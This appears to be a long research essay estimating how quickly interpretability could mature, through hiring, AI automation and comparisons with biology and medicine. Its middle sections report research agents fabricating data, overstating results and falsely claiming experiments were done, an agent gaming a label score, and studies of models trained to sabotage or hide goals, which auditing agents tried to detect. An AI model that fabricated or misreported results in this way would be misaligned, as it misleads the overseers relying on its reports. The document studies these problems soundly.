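Biology took a century partly because it had few people for most of that time. If 93,000 biologists had worked from the start, they would have put in the same 2.4 million researcher-years in 26 years. Interpretability is nowhere near that scale, so a pessimist can argue that it can't match biology's effort at its current size.

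The totals also include every biologist, but only a small fraction of those working before 1966 studied the genetic code or sickle-cell haemoglobin, so either discovery took far fewer researcher-years than the total. Interpretability would need millions of researcher-years only if explaining neural networks were as broad a task as explaining life.

### How much faster a larger field would move

Twenty-six years assumes that a researcher-year is worth the same however many people are working at once. Economists who study research usually allow for diminishing returns, with a formula like this one:

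dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly output responds to staff. If λ is 1, twice as many people make discoveries twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.
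- φ (phi) is how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, researchers have already made the easy ones.

Suppose a field with constant staff has to get from a starting level of knowledge, A₀, to a goal, A₁. Rearranging the formula and adding up the time for each small step gives:

time = [1 ÷ (δ × L^λ)] × ∫ A^(−φ) dA, taken from A₀ to A₁

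The integral depends on the start and the goal but not on the number of researchers. If we compare a small field with a large one that has the same goal, the integral and δ cancel out. The time needed is therefore proportional to L^(−λ).

With a hundred times the staff, a century of work takes one year if λ is 1, about three years if λ is 0.75 (because 100^0.75 is about 32), and ten years if λ is 0.5. The reply that interpretability should simply hire more people is therefore strong even with fairly severe duplication. It is much weaker if λ is as low as 0.2, because the work would still take about 40 years.

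The evidence on λ does not settle which of these cases is closest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, an assumption taken from earlier work by economists. Published estimates vary widely and average only about 0.2, though those based on the number of people doing research tend to be higher. The estimates also describe whole economies or industries. In a field of 150 people, most researchers can find out what the others are doing, so they should avoid some of the duplication found in larger fields. That advantage would shrink as the field grew.

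We can't easily take a value from AI research either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress that people credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, or from ideas that work well only on them. The transformer architecture, for example, improves performance much more with a large training budget than with a small one. Interpretability has the same problem, since its rising feature counts also partly reflect bigger computing budgets.

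More people may also achieve little if they have nothing to run their experiments on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one version of the formula replaces L with a combination of researchers and experiments near the scale of frontier models. The number of such experiments that a company can run is:

experiments = x × (computing power for research ÷ computing power to train a frontier model)

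Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale, x is 1,000. For interpretability, x would depend on how well findings carry over from small models to large ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. The limit on computing power matters most when researchers retrain large models. Inspecting a finished model takes much less computing power, so more researchers could do it at once.

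### When discoveries get harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen sharply in every industry, product and group of firms examined. In its best-known example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects a field to progress in proportion to its size. But Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and each doubling adds more components to a chip than the last. Someone who wants to explain a particular network has a fixed amount to learn and doesn't need to keep doubling anything. In the formula, percentage growth gets harder when φ is below 1, while an individual discovery gets harder only when φ is below 0.

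For the economy as a whole, φ seems to be below 0. The estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply a value of about −1.4. A field with the same φ and a constant staff, starting from nothing, would be halfway to its goal after 19 percent of the total time (0.5^2.4 ≈ 0.19), so the second half would take more than four times as long as the first.

Nobody has measured φ for interpretability. It could be positive, since a reliable list of labelled neurons should make circuits easier to trace. If it is negative, the field's quick early results make the rest look easier than it is. Either way, φ doesn't affect how much a given increase in staff shortens the work, because it cancels out of the comparison.

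### Steps that have to wait

The formula treats all research as work that people can divide among themselves, but some of it is *serial work*, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. If 5 percent of a century's work is serial, no number of researchers can finish in less than five years. The table shows how long the work would take in that case if λ applies to the other 95 percent.

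| Staff | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 15 years | 22 years | 35 years | 65 years |
| 100 times as many | 6 years | 8 years | 15 years | 43 years |
| 1,000 times as many | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | 29 years |

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true share could be much higher. Work that can't be divided among laboratories can also become work that can, as happened with the genetic code. In the eight years between the discovery of the double helix and the deciphering of the first triplet, nobody had a method that other laboratories could use. Several laboratories then divided up the remaining 63 triplets and finished in five years. More laboratories would probably have shortened the second stage more than the first.

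Labelling neurons or features is like the later stage, because a thousand people can each label a neuron without waiting for the others. Tracing circuits can mostly be split up this way too, although people who trace one circuit may need to know about other circuits that share its components.

The search for the right concepts is harder to divide among researchers. They had to build sparse autoencoders and use them on large models before they discovered how poorly the tools did at some practical tasks. But some of the waiting was unnecessary. With a hundred times as many researchers, somebody would have been more likely to re-examine the cat and car neuron before Cammarata did. But the newcomers might also have learned the standard view from their teachers and spent their time building better tools based on it.

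The time it takes to retrain a large model also limits how fast research can go. If a line of research needs ten experiments that each take six months, and each depends on the results of the last, it will take five years however many people work on it. Researchers can avoid this delay when small models are a good enough guide to large ones, since small models train much faster.

A field also takes time to grow, because new researchers have to learn from the few people who already know the subject. If each researcher trained one newcomer a year, the field would double annually and take almost seven years to reach a hundred times its present size.

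Suppose, using the timing argument's dates, that interpretability began in 2014 and that a field of today's size would need a century, as biology did. That leaves 88 years of work in 2026. If λ is 0.75 and none of the work is serial, a hundredfold increase in staff overnight would finish the job in 2029. Doubling the staff every year until it was a hundred times as large would finish it in about 2034, or in about 2039 if λ is 0.5. If the field only kept growing by 21 percent a year, it would finish in about 2044 even with λ at 0.75.

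So hiring could bring the date forward by decades, and even the recent rate of growth makes 2114 look much too late. But it would be hard to finish before the early 2030s by hiring people alone, because most of the new staff would arrive too late to do much. (AI systems that could do the research would not need years of training by senior colleagues, which is one reason people expect more from them.)

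### A genome project or a brain project?

Governments have tried large, concentrated efforts in biology, with very different results. The Human Genome Project aimed to produce the first sequence of the human genome. The *Human Genome Project FAQ* from NHGRI, the American institute that led the work for the National Institutes of Health, says that Congress established the funding in 1990 and set 2005 as the target for finishing. The project finished more than two years early and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the expected $3 billion.

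The 2003 sequence covered just over 90 percent of the human genome, about as much as the technology of the time allowed, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. But researchers could tell how much was left, and laboratories could work on different stretches of DNA and put the pieces together.

Even this project grew gradually. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* shows that American spending rose from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million in 2003. The yearly amounts add up to about $3.8 billion, which is more than the institute's figure, partly because the institute's figure is in 1991 dollars.

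The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 and ran for ten years, with around 500 scientists. Its founder, Henry Markram, said that within a decade it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American, reports that the project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and did not simulate the whole brain.

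The Human Brain Project ran into trouble almost at once. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and early the next year the board dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram. David Hansel, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said the project lacked a list of reasonable questions to address, since its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

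The project still produced a lot. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications from 155 institutions. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and identified six areas of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. They also started a clinical trial with 356 patients to test whether models of individual brains can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. An independent review praised these achievements, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS is the project's successor. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was less satisfied with how the results fitted together: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

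| | Human Genome Project | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1990 to 2003 | 2013 to 2023 |
| Cost | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | €607 million |
| Aim | A first sequence of the human genome | Understanding the brain by simulating it |
| Result | Over 90 percent of the sequence, more than two years early | Atlases, tools and medical applications, but no whole-brain simulation |

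Two projects can't show that a clear goal makes the difference. The genome project also had more money, and reading a sequence of four letters is easier than simulating a brain. The brain project was also unusually badly managed in its early years. But the comparison is consistent with a clear goal mattering, which the formula leaves out. The genome project's leaders could give a new laboratory a piece of the sequence to work on, and they knew when the laboratory had finished. Nobody could divide the work of understanding the brain in the same way.

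Ambitious interpretability currently looks more like the Human Brain Project. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and no existing method scores above zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Hiring 15,000 people to explain a frontier model would probably produce many good papers about parts of the model. The Human Brain Project took roughly 5,000 researcher-years over a decade, more than a field of 150 people would put in over three decades.

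Labelling every neuron in one open model would be closer to the genome project, because funders could specify the product, divide the work and check the labels against the model's behaviour. More than twenty years after the genome project finished, biologists still lack the strongest class of evidence about what most human proteins do. A complete list of a network's parts might likewise leave most of the network unexplained.

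More funding could still achieve a lot between these extremes. The Human Brain Project cost about €120,000 per researcher per year. At a similar cost in dollars, the $1 billion that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a foundation to spend would pay for about 800 people for ten years, although AI researchers and their computers usually cost much more. Added to the present 150, they would make the field about six times as large. If λ is 0.75, the field could then do in ten years what would take forty at its present size, provided that enough of the work was ready to be divided among them. Before circuit tracing could be divided this way, funders would need a test that researchers accept as a measure of success and that existing methods can at least partly pass.

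## How much of the research AI systems can do

A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. This makes *automated interpretability*, in which AI systems do some or all of the work, look more promising than hiring more researchers. How promising it is depends on the task. AI systems have already labeled hundreds of thousands of neurons, and they can often say what each part of a small, known circuit does. They find some of the faults that researchers plant in models. They can run experiments for days without help, but they are much worse at answering open research questions.

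### Labelling neurons and features

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports the results, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the method:

1. Researchers run the small model on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly.
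2. A second model, the explainer, reads these pieces, with the neuron's activity marked on each token, and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A third model, the simulator, reads the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activity and the real activity. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

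For instance, if the description is "deadlines for submissions", the simulator should predict high activity on "due September 1st" and almost none on a recipe.

Over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in one layer. Scores also dropped sharply when researchers tried the method on neurons from larger models. Even a good score shows only that the description predicts when a neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences.

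OpenAI's researchers had a stricter test, which measures whether a description captures what matters to the model's output. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions, and compared the damage with what happened when they held the neuron at its average:

score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activity ÷ change in output with average activity)

This test was too expensive to run on every neuron, so the researchers mostly used the correlation. Goodfire's 2026 test of neuron descriptions, discussed earlier, was similar.

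Transluce, the lab that repaired the "9.11 is bigger than 9.9" error, made the labels better and much cheaper to produce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had the explainer write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a description about technical information scored 0.01, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. They then trained an explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions so that it would write better ones from the start.

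They labelled all 458,752 neurons of this type in the model for about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. On a sample that people had also labelled, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. These labels made the 9.11 repair possible because the researchers used them to find causes that few people would have thought to check, such as Bible verses.

At the same price, labelling the billion features that Amodei thinks a small model may hold would cost about $46 million. A large AI company could afford that, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle to labelling. The accuracy of the labels matters more.

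### How far to trust the labels

Automatic labels are usually right about the text that activates a neuron or feature most strongly, but much less reliable about other text. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels that Delphi, a widely used open-source program, had written for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a small Google model. They judged that 19 failed. Seven covered too much or too little text. Another seven described the text that activated the feature, even though the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Three were hard to read, and two were wrong. With only 50 labels, all from one layer, the true failure rate could be between about 25 and 50 percent.

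They then gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tools to test its own explanations. It could write sentences that should or should not activate a feature, and it could strengthen the feature to see how the output changed. On 27 features, its labels averaged 82 percent, slightly below Delphi's 84 percent. Human experts with similar tools scored 68 percent.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' labels were the best of the three and that the scoring was at fault. For example, one feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label covered all three phrases and scored 59 percent on one of the tests, while Delphi's label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5 percent. The scoring model was apparently better at applying a short label than a careful one. The experts had also tried to cover a feature's weaker activity, which makes up more than 98 percent of its total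 activity and looks much messier than the strongest examples.

This conclusion depends on Parkhamchuk and Payne's own standard for a good label, but their agent's behaviour also suggests that something was wrong with the scores. On one feature, it stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times to try to gain another two percent. To improve their explanations without people, AI systems need a score that goes up when an explanation gets better, but here the score may have gone down when that happened.

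Some features may have no good label. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), some sparse autoencoder features reappeared after retraining from a different random start, and others did not. Labels for the features that reappeared were about 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score. Labels for the others often described surface details, such as punctuation or prefixes. If a feature is an accident of training, a more capable explainer would not help much.

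Labels look better in artificial tests where researchers already know the right answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, whose developers tested it on stand-ins for neurons that they built to respond to known subjects, such as mathematics or sarcasm. SASC identified 88 percent of the subjects, and about 67 percent when the developers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could use. These figures may be too high, because the text came from the same dataset as the subjects.

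Newer systems also choose which features to explain. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes sets of prompts and searches for features whose activity separates one set from another. Another agent then proposes competing explanations of those features and writes prompts to test them.

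### Tracing circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent on six circuits that human researchers had already published. The circuits contained between 8 and 64 attention heads, in models from GPT-2 Small to a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The agent got a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did, so it did not have to find the circuit itself. (Other researchers have written programs for that step.)

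For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to decide between them. It could check which tokens an attention head drew information from, or replace the component's activity with its activity on a different prompt. It then used the results to revise its hypotheses, averaging 4.5 rounds. Finally, a language model grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged how well the explanations matched the published ones.

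The agent's explanations often matched the experts', though not consistently. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass, did about as well, so the ability to design experiments brought no clear benefit on these circuits.

The comparison with experts could also overstate or understate the agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, seemed to have memorised the findings on at least one of the tasks, and it could guess others from superficial clues. In other cases the agent disagreed with the experts and may have been right. The experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of text, the head attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time.

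They suggest a test that needs no published answer. If two components really have the same function, researchers should be able to substitute one for the other without changing the model's behaviour much. This would catch some bad explanations, but two components could be interchangeable even if the description of their shared function is wrong.

An agent that could reliably trace new circuits would make this research much faster. In the earlier estimate, a hundred people would need 40 years to trace a million circuits, with each circuit taking one person a day. If an agent took an hour per circuit, 10,000 copies could trace the million in 100 hours. But no one has shown that an agent can reliably trace the circuits in a frontier model, and someone would still have to decide which of the million explanations to believe.

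### Looking for hidden faults

Auditing a model means investigating it for behaviour that its developers didn't intend. It takes people a lot of time, and according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, they can rarely be sure they have caught everything. To test how well AI agents audit, researchers train models with known faults and see whether the agents find them.

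Anthropic introduced three auditing agents in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named, and 88 percent of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third, an investigator agent that could also use interpretability tools, uncovered a model's hidden goal, but a third-party summary with the same title gives its success rate in this "auditing game" as 13 percent.

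A success rate of 13 percent can still be useful, because agents are cheap to run again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and at least one of twenty about 94 percent of the time. Copies of the same model probably make similar mistakes, so the real figures would be lower. Someone would also have to find the few correct reports among the many wrong ones.

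Only some of this is interpretability, because an agent that only talks to a model does not learn which internal parts are responsible for the model's behaviour. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic developed from this work, has the same limitation. Anthropic used agents of this kind to check Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, to find out which tools help an agent.

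A person and an AI agent working together have done well on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. The person and agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

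### Running a research project

Interpretability research ought to suit AI systems well. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls it a "dream problem" for them because they can run most experiments and test many of their findings on a computer.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from October 2025, describes several months of using research agents. In an early trial, Goodfire gave its agent the genomics model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, a feature that Goodfire's researchers had already described in a paper on the model. Given a short description of the method, the agent also worked out how to make an image generator's faces smile.

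The agents were too optimistic about their own results. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might generate artificial data and plot the trend it expected to see. One described an F1 score of 0.5, a mediocre result on a scale from 0 to 1, as "meaningful signal". Agents also accepted 100 percent accuracy when it came from a mistake in the code. Goodfire reduces these problems by having a second AI system criticise the first one's work, and expects many of them to disappear as models improve. The FAR.AI talk describes a similar problem, in which agents said they had switched off parts of a model although their code showed that they had not.

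Agents have done much better when they had a clear score to raise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

In a broader follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten known kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again. They found a fix for each behaviour without making the model less capable. The best fixes also worked on benchmarks the agents had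 not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85 percent of the gap between a model's original score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the human researchers to 68.

The agents reached their result through repeated testing, but they were compared with ideas from experienced researchers that may not have been tested as many times. If so, the agents may have won because they made more attempts, even if their ideas were no better. That may not matter in practice, since AI systems are good at running many attempts, but the result would be weaker evidence that they can replace an experienced researcher's judgement. The agents also fixed these faults by further training, so they didn't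 need to explain what had caused them.

The results are much weaker for questions without a ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors, who knew the subject well, graded the resulting papers and rejected both.

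Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the results are consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues' agents could check at every step whether they had improved, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Interpretability includes both kinds of work. Researchers can measure their progress when they look for the fewest components that preserve a behaviour, but they have to decide what would count as an answer when they ask whether neurons or features are the right things to study.

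### Models that put activity into words

Instead of labelling parts one by one, some researchers have trained an interpreter model to describe another model's activity in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presents a recent version that starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation (the list of numbers that records the model's state at one point) into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original numbers from the text alone. Training brings the recovered numbers closer to the originals, so the text has to contain the information needed to recover them. Nobody has to write example descriptions, and the method can work at any scale.

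*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) presented the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, in collaboration with Anthropic. Researchers at Anthropic have also trained models to answer questions about their own activations and tested whether these models could uncover bad behaviour that further training had introduced.

This could save researchers a lot of work, because they could read a paragraph instead of thousands of labels. But the training rewards text that the reconstructor can use, which may not be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a formal letter" whenever the model was processing a legal dispute. The reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for and recover the numbers accurately, while a human reader would be misled. Atkinson and Feucht discuss the same danger with neuron descriptions. OpenAI checked for it by asking people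 which descriptions they preferred, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

A more basic objection is that the method replaces one unexplained model with two. Nobody knows in detail how the verbaliser produces its words or how the reconstructor uses them, so anyone who distrusts the original model has reason to distrust its copies. This is a serious problem if the aim is to explain a network by its parts, but less so if the interpreter model is only an instrument, because people can rely on an instrument they don't fully understand as long as they can check its readings. They could plant a known fault in a model and see whether the interpreter reports it. They would still have to assume that it works as well on faults nobody planted.

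Even if the verbaliser correctly describes a model as "planning to rhyme with rabbit", researchers still have to trace a circuit to find out how the model formed the plan and how it will use it.

### Checking, choosing and understanding

As AI systems do more of the experiments, people spend more of their time on the rest of the research. Goodfire reports that human verification was already the main bottleneck in October 2025. Software tests can show whether new code works, but experiments have no such test, so researchers judge from experience when to give up or when a result looks too good to be true. Goodfire does see one advantage over software development, which is that unread experiments don't stop anyone from pursuing related questions, whereas unchecked code can make it hard for people to keep working on the same program.

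People could also get worse at spotting errors as AI systems get better at research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that if training rewards work that reviewers accept, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. These mistakes may not look like human ones, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because systems with the same training are likely to have the same blind spots. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk thinks automation will not advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and says researchers do not yet have the tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.

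Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to interpretability. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a forum post from May 2026, ranks ten fields by how easily people can check the results and how much AI companies stand to gain. Interpretability comes second, with 5 out of 5 for ease of checking and 4 out of 5 for incentive. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, comes first because the post's author thinks the other fields depend on it. The author, who was just entering the field, calls the ranking an educated guess and deliberately gives no dates.

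The score of 5 out of 5 seems too high. It suits methods for steering a model, which researchers can check by looking at the output, but not explanations, since even a careful one-line label for a feature can score badly because it is careful. The author concedes that new methods will probably need human insight. One commenter thinks the hardest parts of safety research to automate are also the most important, though reverse-engineering a whole network may be an exception. Another expects every field to be automated at about the same time, once AI systems can do exploratory research in general.

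*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* also scores ten research areas, including interpretability. Its author argues that safety research has less clear feedback than capabilities research and depends more on new insights, though this comes from about a week's thought and a very uncertain model.

Choosing what to study may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI systems. A thousand agents could have re-examined the cat and car neuron years before Cammarata did, but only if someone had asked them to or they had doubted the standard view themselves. No experiment so far shows that agents are good at questioning standard views.

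People also need time to understand what AI systems find. Transluce labelled each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activity, which produced about 917,000 labels. At ten seconds per label, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them all, and about 1,400 years to read labels for a billion features. People can search the labels or ask an AI system for a summary instead, but a search finds only what they think to look for, and somebody has to check the summary.

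### How much faster interpretability could go

No one appears to have measured how much AI help speeds up interpretability as a whole. Goodfire says all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily, but gives no figure for the speed-up. The studies of agents compare the quality of results, usually on tasks that people already defined, so their findings can't be converted into a speed-up for the field.

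AI systems clearly speed up labelling enormously. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 38 working years to label the half a million neurons that Transluce labelled for $21,000. But the field did not save 38 years, because nobody would have labelled that many by hand. AI systems probably speed up running experiments a lot too, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering themselves. There is no good evidence yet that AI systems help with choosing questions, and checking may even take longer as results pile up.

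We can work out what this would mean for the whole field. Let p be the share of today's work that people still have to do at their old speed, and let m be how many times faster AI systems do the rest. Then:

research speed-up = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ m)

| Share of the work people still do | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 5 |
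| 5 percent | 6.9 | 20 |

These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured p either. If choosing, checking and understanding make up between a fifth and a half of the work, the maximum speed-up is between 5 times (at a fifth) and 2 times (at a half), however good the agents are at the rest. That seems a reasonable upper limit for AI systems with the abilities described here, if the number of human researchers stays the same.

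In the last section's example, a field of today's size still had 88 years of work to do in 2026. At twice the speed, it would finish in 2070, and at five times the speed, in about 2044. For the field to finish by 2034, AI would have to make it 11 times faster on average, starting now. That would be possible only if people had to do less than about 9 percent of the work, so AI systems would have to do most of the checking and make most of the decisions about what to study.

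An experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could list interpretability questions, randomly assign each one to a team with or without AI help, and record how long each team takes to reach an answer that survives independent checks. The recorded time would have to include the checks, because they are the part of the work that AI has sped up least.

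## How much understanding safety requires

Doctors have often prevented or treated diseases that nobody could explain. If people can make AI safe without being able to explain it, the century biology took is the wrong measure, because useful tools may arrive long before the science matures. Medicine's record partly supports this hope, but it also includes drugs that killed patients because doctors had misunderstood what they were treating.

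### Treatments that came before explanations

In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, took matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Some weeks later he exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Vaccination spread quickly, although nobody knew that viruses or antibodies existed. Doctors also used anaesthesia and aspirin long before anyone understood how they worked.

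| Treatment | First use | First good evidence of how it works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination | 1796 | 1890: blood from immunised animals can protect others, because of what we now call antibodies | 94 years |
| Ether as an anaesthetic for surgery, shown publicly in Boston | 1846 | 1984: anaesthetics can act directly on proteins, and need not dissolve in the fatty membranes of cells | 138 years |
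| Aspirin, sold by Bayer | 1899 | 1971: aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever | 72 years |

The dates of the explanations are debatable because each discovery explained only part of the mechanism. Researchers still cannot fully explain how anaesthetics make people unconscious.

Doctors could use drugs without knowing how they worked because they could see the results. For example, they could see whether an anesthetic kept a patient asleep through an operation. Rare harms were harder to see. Aspirin had been on sale for 83 years when the US Surgeon General advised against giving it to children with flu or chickenpox, because of a link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness.

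A wrong idea of the mechanism can do more damage than no idea at all. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore tried to prevent these deaths with drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this treatment on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

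Doctors discovered this by comparing two groups and counting deaths, without having to work out the true mechanism. When medicine lacks understanding, it usually relies on trials like this, which work if doctors measure the outcome they care about and patients in the trial respond like patients outside it.

### Three possible requirements

How much understanding safety requires depends on what people need to be able to do with it. There are at least three possibilities, from easiest to hardest:

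- **Noticing a known kind of fault.** Researchers already know what they are looking for and have examples with and without it. They need a detector that tells the two apart, but they don't need to know how the model produces the fault. This is close to naming the parts in biology. Pauling could identify sickle haemoglobin eight years before Ingram found out what was wrong with it.
- **Finding an unknown fault.** Researchers have no examples, so they need tools that turn up things they didn't think to look for. They then have to follow the cause far enough to tell a real fault from a coincidence. This is like explaining one mechanism, except that they have to do it again for each fault.
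- **Ruling out any hidden fault.** Researchers have to show that the model will not do anything dangerous in any situation, including those that nobody has tried. This is like predicting a whole system, which biologists cannot yet do for a worm with 302 neurons.

How long interpretability will take depends on how much understanding safety requires. Building detectors for known faults would take far less than a century, but ruling out every hidden fault may take longer, since biology still cannot do that for living things.

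People have made some progress on unknown faults. Before Amodei wrote his 2025 essay, his company had one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents investigated deliberately misaligned models more successfully when they could read plain-English descriptions of the models' activity. Some agents succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the fault. But in exercises like these, the investigators know there is something to find.

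One proposal for ruling out faults is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, gives a good reason to doubt this would work. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that helps people commit murder or to one that recognises weapons in luggage. Whether the feature is dangerous depends on what the rest of the model does with it, so a complete list of features would not be enough.

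### Full understanding or useful tools

Leo Gao thinks researchers should still aim to understand networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he compares today's safety methods to fixing a broken program by changing likely-looking settings until it runs. The program works, but you don't know why, so you can't tell when it will stop working. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look very different from current models. The better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to work on AGI too, or at least the more likely they are to foresee that it won't.

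This argument is stronger for AI than it would have been for medicine. Ether affects people today much as it did in 1846, so surgeons could rely on experience. But AI companies replace their best models every few months, and experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

The commenter who doubted that anyone could answer even one question about a model with certainty also objects to the goal, because no person could hold all of a model's detail in mind. The commenter asks why anyone would still call the work ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only much better supported than today's.

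Full understanding would guarantee that nothing is hidden, but the commenter gives good reasons to think nobody will get such a guarantee. Researchers need much less understanding to address Gao's point about methods that fail without warning. To know when a detector will stop working, they have to understand what it responds to, but they can leave most of the network unexplained.

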